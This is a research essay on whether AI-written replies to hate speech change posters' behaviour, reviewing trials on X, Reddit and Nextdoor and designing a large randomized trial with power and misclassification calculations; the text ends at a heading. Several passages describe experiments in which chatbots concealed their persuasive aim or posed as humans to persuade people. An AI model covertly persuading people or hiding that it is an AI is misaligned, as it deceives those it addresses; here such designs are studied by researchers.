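Someone who resents being corrected by a machine would react to the disclosed bot, but would react to the others only if they could tell from the text that a machine wrote it. The two live trials on X tested few of the possible combinations.

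| Replies | Who wrote them | Did the account disclose AI? | Tailored to the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish trial, 2023 | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 trial, 2024: AI-written | Llama 3 | No | Yes |
| Llama 3 trial, 2024: generic | People | No AI to disclose | No |

The Llama 3 trial changed authorship and tailoring together, never separately, and Podolak and colleagues compared their bot only with no reply. Comparing the two trials wouldn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because they also differed in language, model, topic and outcome. A trial that varied authorship, tailoring and labelling independently would need eight conditions.

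The Llama 3 trial narrows the possible explanations a little. All its replies were single public messages from the same kind of account, so a lack of standing, unwanted attention or too few messages could make every reply weak. None of these alone would explain why some AI-written replies did worse than generic ones, but recognition or tone could.

### Do readers notice AI text, and do they mind?

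In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024), two research assistants tried to tell human-written replies from those written by Llama 2. When the team had only prompted the model, the assistants were almost always right, with an F1 score of about 0.95 out of 1. When the team had first trained the model on example replies, the score fell to 0.55, which is close to guessing.

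The untrained model's replies had obvious patterns, such as using stock phrases about constructive dialogue and criticising individual words while missing the point of the insult. When someone used "retard" as general abuse, it would explain that the word describes people with a mental disability. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The assistants also knew they were looking for AI text, whereas a sender on X sees one reply in the middle of an argument.

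The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that tailoring makes people suspect a reply is AI-written. Some of the human replies that confused the assistants were templates written by paid crowdworkers, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable". The generic replies in the Llama 3 trial were also templates, so senders may have suspected just as often that those were AI-written. Suspicion also depends on the reader. Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which people who knew Twitter well were more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagreed with it.

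Most experiments with labels suggest that knowing an AI wrote a message changes little about how people respond to it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect.

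Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, likewise found that an AI label made little difference in conversations. A chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 UK adults and shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. The experiment ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label told them almost nothing new. The researchers warn that labels may work differently in social media feeds, where readers may not know who wrote a post.

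In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were debating an AI and the rest that they were debating an "expert", so that the second group would believe they were talking to a person. Conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups, but the deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly meant a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

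One experiment did find that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with the same chatbot, presented as either an AI or a human. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 with the human one. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants also found the supposed human more neutral and less threatening to their freedom.

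However, the team excluded 87people who doubted that they were talking to a human, by a rough calculation a third of the human-label group. If people who found the arguments unconvincing were also more likely to suspect a machine, removing them would make the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded participants had started with beliefs similar to those of the people who remained, but they may still have reacted differently to the conversation.

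Some of the evidence for a penalty also concerns only what people think of a message, and a reader can dislike the source but still change their mind. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or said they liked vaccine messages less, when these were labelled as coming from an AI.

Recognition is therefore a weaker explanation than its popularity suggests. It also doesn't explain why the human-written appeals to empathy in the Llama 3 trial did almost as badly on deletions as the AI-written ones. But the results of the label experiments may not apply to real replies, because every participant had agreed to take part and none had just been rebuked in public by a stranger. Researchers could test resentment of AI by posting the same replies from matching accounts with and without a label. To test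 whether people recognise unlabelled AI text, they could post each AI-written reply both unedited and edited until readers couldn't tell it from a person's.

### Who is the bot to say so?

A reminder of a group's norms should be more persuasive when it comes from someone whose approval the hateful poster values. Munger's experiment fits this idea, since only the white account with many followers clearly reduced white men's use of a slur. A bot belongs to no group and risks nothing by replying. If this makes its reminders less persuasive, labelling a reply as AI-written should weaken "people here don't talk like that" more than it weakens a checkable fact.

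The evidence on bots is indirect. Some participants in the Civilbot study found a machine's declarations of solidarity hollow, even when they came from the platform's official bot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some people to see a model as politically biased. Those people rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger version of the treatment. Someone who posts hate speech could easily assume that a bot defending immigrants is politically biased.

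In the focus groups run by Dinkar and colleagues, one campaigning organisation feared that a bot would confirm the stereotype of the humourless feminist, so it preferred a funny bot. Some young survivors thought senders would take a male persona more seriously, but others wanted the bot to have no gender.

To test directly whether it matters who replies, researchers could post identical replies from a disclosed bot, a stranger and a respected member of the community that the hate speech's author belongs to. Some replies would be factual and others would appeal to norms. The replier's standing in that community should matter most for the appeals to norms.

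### Preachy replies

Language models often sound preachy. Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to produce good conversational outcomes, and it kept repeating lines like "I encourage you to strive for inclusivity, empathy, and respect for all people". AI-written replies averaged 2.37 on a politeness scale from 0 to 7, and human ones averaged 2.14, a small but statistically significant difference.

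In the Llama 3 trial, some of the preachiness came from the prompt. The researchers told the model that its role was to promote "more respectful and inclusive dialogue", and it answered a complaint about Muslims with "Let's focus on building bridges, not stereotypes." But the human-written appeals to empathy were just as preachy. One ended, "Let's commit to kindness and build connections, not divisions." The generic warnings, such as "The internet has a long memory", mostly appealed to the original poster's self-interest, and they had the best results of the four kinds of reply.

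This pattern fits a problem with tone better than a problem with AI authorship. But the data are noisy, nobody predicted the pattern, and other evidence points against tone as the cause. Moral appeals reduced incivility in Munger's study of political arguments before the 2016 election. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, switching to less condescending bots did not measurably change what people posted later.

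Tone is probably the easiest explanation to test. The same model could write two replies to each hateful post, one moralising and one matter-of-fact, with the same facts and length, and researchers could post one of them at random. If tone is the problem, the matter-of-fact replies should do better whether or not readers know that an AI wrote them.

### Pressure and resistance

Reactance is psychologists' term for the resistance people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom. It can lead them to do more of whatever they were told to stop. An AI's lack of standing would only make its reply ineffective, but reactance could lead the person to post more hate speech.

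A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. The shift in attitudes fell by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier.

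Someone whose hateful post gets a public reply is in a similar position, because the reply's purpose is usually obvious. Experiments where the model hides its aim may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive counterspeech is, whoever writes it. But knowing the aim weakened the chatbot's effect without reversing it, so the experiment gives more support to the idea that resistance makes replies less effective than to the idea that it makes them harmful. Some of the drop may also have come from learning that the chatbot had been told to conceal its aim, which wouldn't apply to an open reply.

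Data from real arguments loosely fit the idea. In the Reddit exchanges that Song and colleagues collected for *Echoes of Discord*, senders were more likely to come back when the reply contained more second-person words like "you" and more negative emotion. But nobody assigned the replies at random, and most senders who came back posted no more hate.

To test for reactance, researchers could phrase the same information as an instruction ("delete this") or as a question that leaves the choice to the sender, and compare both with no reply. They should look closely at the first few hours, when a defiant sender would be most likely to post again.

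### Giving trolls what they want

Some people post hateful things to get a reaction, so even a well-written rebuttal rewards them. Marcus Hutchins's time-wasting bot relies on this desire for a reaction. A reply may also bring them a larger audience, as the extra answers from other users in the Polish trial suggest.

The generic warning in the Llama 3 trial didn't make senders behave worse. If attention were the main problem, all four kinds of reply should have done so. Attention could still matter for a minority of senders whose reactions don't show up in the average.

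If attention rewards a minority of the people who post hate speech, replies should increase hateful posting mainly in that group, and a public reply should do so more than a private message with the same words. Researchers could identify this group before a trial from past behaviour, for instance by counting how often each person prolonged arguments with strangers.

### Is one message simply too little?

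A reply may fail simply because two or three sentences from a stranger can't outweigh years of habit and the approval of friends. This would explain the many null results, but not why a reply might make things worse. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* recommends testing repeated interventions.

A single message can sometimes change an opinion, as the policy messages did both with and without AI labels. Obermaier and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with a model were only 2.9 points more persuasive than static messages on a 100-point scale. What people post seems harder to change than their opinion of a policy, since the private conversations on Reddit had no measurable effect on posting, even with several messages from each side.

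A trial could randomly assign senders of hate speech to get one reply, several replies over a few weeks, or none. The follow-up should continue after the final reply, because senders tired of hearing from strangers might go quiet only while the replies keep coming.

### When people post what a model drafted

Volunteers could use AI to draft replies and post them under their own names. This could help if AI replies fail because a bot lacks standing, but not if they fail because of the way models write, since the text would be the same.

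Volunteers may not want AI to help write their replies. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites research in which people hesitated to use replies written entirely by AI because they lacked a personal voice. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter form of assistance by asking 550 people to answer posts sceptical of vaccines, either alone or with one of three AI writing tools.

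| Writers' ratings of their own replies, out of 7 | Alone | With AI (range across the three tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 5.69 | 5.98 to 6.16 |
| Sounds like me (authentic tone) | 6.28 | 5.74 to 5.83 |

In one experiment, using AI made people think their replies were more effective but less like their own voice. It didn't make them significantly more willing to post (p = 0.462), although people who thought their reply was effective were generally more willing. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. A rough calculation from the reported associations suggests that the gain in perceived effectiveness would raise willingness by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which a study with about 137 people per group would usually miss. Nobody posted the replies, so the experiment can't show how readers would have reacted.

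Obermaier and colleagues propose that AI help with logical or calming replies while people handle empathy and solidarity. They cite research in which people rated AI-generated and AI-assisted text as less empathic than text written by humans alone. The proposal is sensible, but the results for human-written appeals to empathy in the Llama 3 trial give it little support. Those appeals were written in advance, though, and a volunteer who has read the post might do better.

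An experiment could help to separate the explanations by randomly assigning volunteers to write replies with or without AI and post them from their own accounts. Both sets of replies would come from real people with the same standing, so if the AI-assisted replies did worse, the text would be the likely cause.

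## What study would answer the question?

To find out whether AI-written replies change behaviour, researchers would need to randomly assign tens of thousands of people who have just posted hate speech to get different kinds of reply, or none, and follow them for months. Nobody has published such a trial, but earlier experiments have used most of these methods, and their weaknesses show what a better one has to do differently.

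### The effect to estimate

"Does counterspeech work?" is too vague to test. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* classifies counterspeech by who speaks, which strategy they use, whom they address and why, and researchers have to specify all four before they begin. The main question could be whether adults who post hate speech in English on a particular platform write more or fewer hateful posts over the next twelve weeks if they receive one AI-written reply tailored to their post than if they receive no reply.

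This wording commits the researchers to one main outcome and one main comparison, which they would preregister. Otherwise, with 15 pairs of groups and ten outcomes, they could make 150 comparisons, far more than the 18 in the Llama 3 trial. They can still report deletions, likes and the other outcomes as secondary, correcting for multiple comparisons.

A count of the sender's later hateful posts is a better main outcome than deletion because it is closer to what counterspeakers hope to change. Deletion is easy to measure, but a sender can delete one post and write ten more. The count of hateful posts also falls when people post less of everything, so the researchers should report the number of harmless posts next to it.

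The comparison should include every sender the researchers assigned, even those who never read the reply. A charity can't make people read its replies either, so this comparison measures the effect it would get in practice.

### Six groups

All the counterspeech replies should use the same strategy and be about the same length. Otherwise, AI and human replies might have different effects only because, for example, one set contains explanations and the other contains warnings. This problem affected the Llama 3 trial. The invented examples below are all warnings, written in reply to the post about Mill Road.

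| Group | Who writes the reply, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | | |
| Neutral | A person, in advance | "Has this been in the local news?" |
| Generic, human-written | A counterspeaker, in advance | "Employers can find posts like this years later." |
| Tailored, human-written | A counterspeaker, after reading the post and thread | "The families on Mill Road use this page, and so do people you work with." |
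| Generic, AI-written | A model, in advance | "What you post here could come up at your next job interview." |
| Tailored, AI-written | A model, after getting the post and thread | "People on Mill Road will see this, and your boss might too." |

To test the effect of disclosure separately, half the replies in each AI group carry a line saying that an AI wrote them. The human-written replies can't carry that line because it would be false.

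| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Tailored AI and no reply | Whether posting these replies does good or harm overall |
| Neutral and no reply | The effect of getting any reply at all |
| Generic human and neutral | What the warning adds |
| Tailored human and generic human | Tailoring, when people write |
| Tailored AI and generic AI | Tailoring, when a model writes |
| Generic AI and generic human | AI authorship, without tailoring |
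| Tailored AI and tailored human | AI authorship, with tailoring |
| Labelled AI and unlabelled AI | Disclosure |

These comparisons only work if everything else is equal, so the same accounts should post all the replies after the same delay, and the human writers and the model should have the same information. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* varies whether a model gets the sender's profile, the conversation or the community's norms. If the proposed trial gave the profile only to the model, it would test access to profiles as well as authorship. Each generic group needs dozens of messages from several writers or prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad sentence.

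The group that receives neutral replies is the most controversial. Gennaro and colleagues left it out because they worried that neutral replies might make hateful posts more visible. That's a reasonable worry, but counterspeech could also make those posts more visible, and without a neutral group nobody can tell how much of a result comes from the extra attention. As a compromise, an independent monitor could track view counts and stop the neutral replies if the posts that receive them spread clearly further than posts with no reply.

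### Screen and draft first, then assign

To avoid the uneven screening that weakened the Polish trial, the researchers should finish all the checking before anyone knows which group a post will join:

1. Software flags a possible case of hate speech, and two people confirm it.
2. A counterspeaker and a model each draft a tailored reply, and the software picks a neutral reply and two generic ones.
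3. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote what checks all five replies. If any of them is unusable, the post leaves the trial.
4. The software checks that the post is still online.
5. The computer assigns the post to a group and publishes one reply or none.

The fourth step matters because some senders delete their posts within hours without prompting. Gennaro and colleagues checked the control group for these deletions at the time a reply would have gone out, and removed from every group the senders who had already deleted their posts.

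All five steps have to happen quickly, because a reply posted the next morning would miss most of the bystanders. In a study of Polish tweets, Podolak and colleagues found that 80% of the tweets had received at least 80% of their eventual views within twelve hours, while fewer than half had done so within five.

This procedure limits the results to posts that both the model and the human writers can answer acceptably, so the researchers should publish how many posts they dropped and why. It also wastes a lot of work, since at least four of every five drafts are never posted. If a person needs five minutes to write a tailored reply, writing them for 65,000 posts would take about 5,400 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

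### Keeping the groups apart

Suppose two people post hateful comments in the same Mill Road thread, and the computer assigns one to get a reply and the other to get none. Both will probably read the reply. If it calms both equally, the trial will find no effect. The reply's effect on the person assigned none is called spillover, and it can hide harms as well as benefits.

Assigning whole threads to a group solves the simplest version of the problem. Only the first person to post hate speech in a thread enters the trial. If that person later posts hate speech in another thread, they stay in their original group and get no second reply.

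In a small forum, the same people meet in thread after thread, so the researchers would have to assign whole communities instead. That requires more participants because people in one community tend to behave alike, and each additional person from it provides less new information. The number needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Randomly assigning whole communities instead of individuals multiplies the number of participants a trial needs by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of participants per community and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in behaviour that is between communities. With 21 participants per community and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, so the trial needs twice as many people. It therefore makes sense to assign threads on a large platform such as X, and to assign whole communities only where regulars know each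 other.

Researchers can also measure spillover. They could leave some communities without replies and, in others, reply in half the threads. If senders who got no reply in the second group behave differently from senders in the first, the replies are affecting people who didn't receive them.

### Accounts that disappear and effects that fade

Gennaro and colleagues lost 339 of their 2,441 senders (14%) in four weeks, mostly to suspension. If accounts kept disappearing at that rate, 36% would be gone after twelve weeks. Losses are most harmful to a study's results when they differ between groups. The loss rate in one of the perspective groups was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference slightly larger than the effect on deletions. The researchers checked that their results held when they included the missing people and assigned them a constant value for each outcome.

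Even if both groups lose the same number of accounts, a lot of uncertainty remains. In a hypothetical study with two groups of 1,000 senders, researchers can no longer see 100 accounts in each. Among the 900 they can still see in each group, 63 senders (7%) deleted their post in the group that got no reply, and 81 (9%) did in the group that got one. If all the missing senders in the no-reply group deleted their posts and none of those in the reply group did, the reply lowered deletions by 8.2 percentage points. In the opposite case, it raised them by 11.8 points. Neither extreme is likely, but missing accounts could easily outweigh a two-point effect.

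Researchers can lose less data by collecting it every day, so that someone who disappears in week nine still contributes eight weeks. They can check for deletions after a week, before most of the losses occur. They can also check whether the sender or the platform removed a post, as *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* did using a separate X data service.

Suspended and private accounts need different treatment. A suspended account posts nothing, so its count after suspension is zero, although its owner may have opened another account. But if a reply led bystanders to report more senders, the resulting suspensions would lower the count and make the reply look successful, so the study must record suspensions as a separate outcome. Private accounts should not be counted as zero, because their owners may still be posting hate that researchers can't see.

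The long follow-up is worth these difficulties because a short one can greatly overstate a reply's effect. Suppose a sender normally writes two hateful posts a week, and a reply halves that for one week and then has no effect. A one-week study would show a 50% reduction, but over twelve weeks the total falls from 24 posts to 23, or about 4%. Munger's experiment, in which the effect had faded by the second month, suggests this is a realistic concern. The researchers should publish week-by-week results and check again after six months.

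### How many people?

The formula used earlier to judge the Llama 3 trial can also set the size of a new one. Detecting a rise in deletions from 5.1% to 8.7%, the result for human-written perspective messages, with 80% power takes about 770 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 7% to 8% takes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.07 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ 0.01² ≈ 10,900

The second effect is less than a third as large, so it needs about 14 times as many people.

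The right figure depends on the smallest effect worth having. One extra deletion per hundred replies is a small result for volunteers, who would spend more than eight hours writing those replies at five minutes each. It might be worthwhile if a model writes the replies, because at the five cents per reply that Podolak and colleagues paid in 2023, a hundred cost about $5, not counting human checks. A trial of AI-written replies therefore needs to detect smaller effects than a trial of human-written ones.

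With 10,900 people per group, the trial could detect differences of about 0.04 standard deviations in any outcome, including later hateful posts. Gennaro and colleagues estimated an effect about twice that size on later xenophobic posts but had too few people to confirm it. The trial could also adjust for each person's hateful posting in the previous twelve weeks. If that has a correlation of 0.7 with their hateful posting afterwards, the adjustment would remove about half the unexplained variation, so the trial would need only about half as many people for that outcome.

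Six groups of 10,900 make 65,400 people. Some comparisons can combine the counterspeech groups. To estimate the average effect of tailoring, for example, researchers can compare the two tailored groups with the two generic ones. The two AI groups together also provide 10,900 labelled and 10,900 unlabelled replies. Testing whether tailoring helps AI-written replies more than human-written ones is much harder, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

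Bär and colleagues recruited 2,778 people in seven weeks, checking posts by hand. At that pace, recruiting 65,400 would take more than three years. A team with a smaller budget should drop groups instead of shrinking them all. With 32,700 people, it could compare no reply, generic human-written replies and tailored AI-written replies. This would answer a charity's main questions, though it couldn't separate the effects of tailoring and AI authorship. Alternatively, a study with six groups of about 1,000 could show whether the effect of AI-written replies matches the best estimate for human-written ones. That would be useful, but a null result wouldn't rule out smaller benefits or harms.

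### When software counts the hateful posts

Nobody can read every post by 65,400 people over twelve weeks, so a classifier has to count the hateful ones. Podolak and colleagues built two classifiers, which caught 64% and 70% of the hateful tweets in testing. Suppose the trial's classifier catches 70% of hateful posts and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones. If the true share of hateful posts is h, the classifier flags:

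0.70h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.65h

The 0.05 is the same in every group, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. The measured difference is therefore 65% of the true one. A fall from 10% to 6% would be measured as a fall from 11.5% to 8.9%.

The problem is worse when hate speech is rare. If 3% of posts are hateful, the classifier flags 6.95% of all posts, and about 70% of those it flags are harmless. If the researchers examined one post from each person, detecting a fall from 3% to 2% would take about 3,800 people per group with perfect labels and about 23,000 with this classifier. Examining more posts per person would reduce the number of extra people needed, because some of the classifier's errors average out.

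For comparison, *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* examines a medical trial in which software reads patients' notes to identify conversations about the goals of their care. The researchers expected about a third of patients to have one. If the software labelled every patient correctly, the smallest difference the trial could detect would be 5.4 percentage points. If it were right only 80% of the time, both for patients who had the conversation and for those who didn't, that figure would still be under 10. Hateful posts are usually much rarer than these conversations, so a counterspeech trial needs a classifier that raises very few false alarms, even if it misses more hate.

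False alarms also distort a simple count of flagged posts. Suppose someone writes 100 posts, three of them hateful. On average, the classifier flags 2.1 of the hateful posts and 4.85 of the harmless ones. If a reply leads this person to write a fifth fewer harmless posts but the same number of hateful ones, flagged posts fall by 14%, and the reply appears to have reduced hate speech.

Errors that are the same in every group usually make an effect look smaller, as *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains for medical trials. Errors that differ between groups are worse because they can make an effect appear where there is none, or make a real one appear reversed. In the following example, 10% of posts are hateful in both groups, so the reply has no effect.

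| What happens after a reply | Flagged, no reply | Flagged, reply | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders write as before | 11.5% | 11.5% | None |
| Senders swap slurs for insinuation, and the classifier catches only 50% of hateful posts | 11.5% | 9.5% | Hate speech falls |
| Senders argue about the words they used, and the classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless posts | 11.5% | 14.2% | Hate speech rises |

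Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the reply itself changes how people write. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) warns that uneven errors can produce a false finding even in a properly blinded experiment. Even small differences in error rates matter. In simulations from *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, detecting 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among unvaccinated people raised the estimated odds ratio by 9%. Swapping the two figures lowered it by 4%.

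To fix this, human coders should label a sample of posts from every group without knowing which group each post came from. The researchers can then estimate the classifier's errors separately for each group and correct the totals. They would need about 350 hateful posts from each group to detect that the classifier catches 70% of hateful posts in one group but only 60% in another. If only 3% of posts are hateful, a random sample would need nearly 12,000 posts per group. The coders should therefore read extra posts that the classifier flagged or scored as borderline, and the analysis should give those posts less weight.

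### Measuring persuasion and de-escalation together

A fall in hateful posts wouldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind. *Taming Toxic Talk* tracked people's posts but not their attitudes, and recommends adding surveys. After twelve weeks, the new trial could invite a random half of each trial group to answer questions about several social issues, including their attitudes towards the group they had attacked. With respondents' permission, researchers would link these answers to their posting records. The other half would get no survey, in case answering one changes what people post before the six-month check.

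| | Hateful posts fall | Hateful posts don't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes improve | Persuasion may explain the change | People changed their minds but not their habits |
| Attitudes don't improve | The reply deterred people, or they moved elsewhere | No sign that the reply worked |

Few people would answer the survey. If 10% of those invited did, each group would have about 545 responses, enough to detect a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. That would reveal an effect as large as the one from conversations about antisemitic conspiracy theories (0.64), but one public reply will probably have a much smaller effect. People who resented the reply might refuse the survey, so researchers should compare response rates between groups and check whether respondents had posted more or less hate before the trial than people who didn't answer.

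De-escalation happens in the first few messages after the reply, so two coders could read what the sender writes next and class it as an apology, calm disagreement, the same prejudice in milder words, or open hostility. They should count silence as a separate result, since it may be one of the better ones. The coders shouldn't see the reply, because knowing that the sender was answering a polite message could make the answer seem ruder.

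The study needs the neutral group because senders who got no reply have nothing to answer, so their next message isn't comparable. If 40% of senders respond to a warning with hostility, that could be a reaction to the warning or just how they treat strangers. The neutral group's responses to the neutral question would help separate the two. To compare replying with not replying, researchers can count hateful comments by anyone in the thread over the next two days.

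A third set of outcomes covers bystanders. Coders could record whether each new comment from another user supports the hateful post, opposes it or attacks the account that replied, which would settle what the extra comments in the Polish trial left unclear. They should count people as well as comments, so that many comments from one user aren't mistaken for a reaction from many users. The analysis should treat a deleted post's like count as cut off at deletion, because the post can't gain any more likes. Researchers could also record whether members of the attacked group who were already in the thread keep commenting.

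On some platforms, researchers could test the effect on bystanders directly by showing the same reply to some readers and hiding it from others. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside researchers can alter working parts of open networks such as Bluesky, including apps, feeds and moderation services. An experiment in an app altered this way could randomly assign readers instead of threads and compare what the two groups later like and write.

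### What 200,000 Nextdoor users can show

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, that tested whether hiding offensive content changes what people do. Each trial had 100,000 users, which is close to the scale this design needs. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, and the researchers controlled the analysis.

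In the first trial, in 2022, the filter hid offensive comments only after a user had reported them. By then many people had already seen them, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The users' other behaviour didn't measurably change, but one might not expect such a weak treatment to change it. The second trial began in November 2023 and used Perspective API to score posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. The filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Again, users with the filter visited, read and posted about as much as the control group, and the amount of offensive content they wrote didn't fall.

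The second null result is more informative because the researchers could show that the treatment had reached people. A counterspeech trial needs a similar check on whether the people who sent the hate speech opened the reply. If only half of them did, a two-point effect among readers would appear as a one-point effect overall, and detecting it would take about four times as many people.

Only one of the second trial's 13 other measures differed between the groups. The average toxicity of the comments people viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it (p = 0.005). The p-value is just above the Bonferroni threshold for 13 tests, and a filter that hides toxic comments should produce a small fall anyway.

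Grüning and Katsaros calculate that each trial could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. The practical size of such an effect depends on the behaviour. The table applies this threshold to the first trial's averages after the filter began.

| Behaviour | Average per person | Standard deviation | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 25 | 38 | 3% |
| Comments written | 0.70 | 5.4 | 15% |
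| Offensive comments written | 0.012 | 0.34 | More than 50% |

The trial gives strong evidence that filtering didn't change how often people visited. But even with 100,000 users, it could have missed a 30% fall in offensive comments, because so few users wrote any. About 82% of users had written nothing in the month before. The proposed trial would avoid much of this problem by enrolling only people who had just posted hate speech.

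The Nextdoor trials also show that what a study can find depends on whom it assigns. Both filters hid offensive posts from readers in the test group but not from readers in the control group, whichever group the post's author belonged to. Authors in both groups therefore lost a similar part of their audience, so comparing the groups couldn't show any effect of that loss. The trials tested whether seeing less offensive content makes people write less of it. To learn whether people stop posting offensive content when fewer neighbours see it, researchers would have to assign authors, or whole neighbourhoods, to the filter.

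## Who can run such experiments, and on what terms?

The company that owns a platform could run the proposed trial most easily. It can divide users into groups, control who sees a reply and record what they read, much as Nextdoor did with its filters. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that platforms routinely run experiments on their users, usually without telling them, but rarely let outside researchers take part. Outsiders have to post replies from ordinary accounts under rules that the company can change. They also have to decide how much to tell people who did not volunteer to be studied.

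### Why telling people can spoil the result

Researchers can tell people that they are in a study and that a bot wrote the reply. Telling them about the study is harder to reconcile with a fair test, because people often behave better when they know someone is watching. A researcher who asks for consent right after a hateful post has also already shown the sender that someone noticed it.

Asking for consent can hide the effect of a reply, because the request itself may lead senders to delete their posts. Suppose 7% of senders delete their post if nobody contacts them, and 10% delete it when researchers write to ask for consent. If a reply would have persuaded only the people who already delete their posts because of the request, the treatment and control groups both end up at 10% and the trial finds no effect.

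A label on the bot does less damage. It changes the treatment, but the senders in the control group still hear nothing.

### Labels, debriefing and permission

The three main field experiments with AI handled this conflict differently.

| Experiment | What the senders knew | Main cost to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Podolak and colleagues, X | The account's profile said it was a bot | Results apply only to openly declared bots |
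| Bär and colleagues, X | Nothing until the experiment ended | Results apply only to replies that seem to come from a person |
| Foote and colleagues, Reddit | An invitation explained the bot and the study | Results apply only to people who agreed to talk |

Podolak and colleagues informed a university ethics committee, worked under its supervision and had a person check every reply. But their disclosure was only partial, because a sender who didn't open the profile could have taken the reply for a person's. Nobody knows how many senders realised they were talking to a bot, so the experiment can't show how much the bot label mattered.

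Bär and colleagues got approval from an ethics board at LMU Munich for the experiment in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. They argue that X users consent to receiving public replies when they accept the terms of service. That is true, but consenting to replies is different from consenting to take part in an experiment. When the experiment ended, the researchers sent one collective debriefing that explained its aims and methods, and gave people time to have their data removed. Debriefing each person sooner might have exposed the accounts posting the replies while the experiment was still running.

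Only 15 people withdrew, about 0.6% of those still in the study. Some of the rest probably never read the message, so we can't conclude that they all approved.

Some universities have stricter rules. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers in its arts and social sciences faculty, requires written consent before a study begins. Online, participants can give this consent by clicking on a statement, but not just by continuing with the study. Researchers who collect data covertly must explain the deception immediately afterwards and get each person's explicit written consent to use the data.

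That last rule would have drastically changed the results of the experiment with Llama 3. If 9% of the people had agreed, the same share that accepted the gentler invitation on Reddit, about 48 would have remained in each group instead of 533. The smallest change in deletions that the experiment could reliably detect would have grown from 4.4 percentage points to about 15. The remaining groups might not have been comparable either. Senders who were furious about a reply would probably have refused, leaving calmer ones in the data and making the reply look better than it was.

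Foote and colleagues had the clearest permission. They discussed the risks with moderators, who gave them access to moderation records, and every participant consented beforehand. But only four of the moderators they approached expressed interest. Three of those four moderated more than one community, so the trial covered seven. Communities whose moderators welcome researchers may be better run than most.

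This approach suits private conversations, where the bot needs a willing partner anyway. For public replies, moderators could announce that a research bot may answer some comments over the next six months, without saying which. The notice would reach the treatment and control groups equally. But it might make everyone more careful and lead people to mistake human replies for the bot's. X as a whole has no equivalent of a subreddit's moderators to ask.

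Researchers could also recruit people openly but hide the treatment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The open conversation was also far more concentrated, so the gap can't be attributed to disclosure alone, but the experiment does show that hiding persuasion doesn't guarantee that it will change attitudes.

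A counterspeech experiment might invite people to join a study of online discussion and withhold some details until the end. Participants would know they were being observed, though many might forget after a few weeks. Recruitment is the harder problem, because people who regularly post hate speech have little reason to sign up.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

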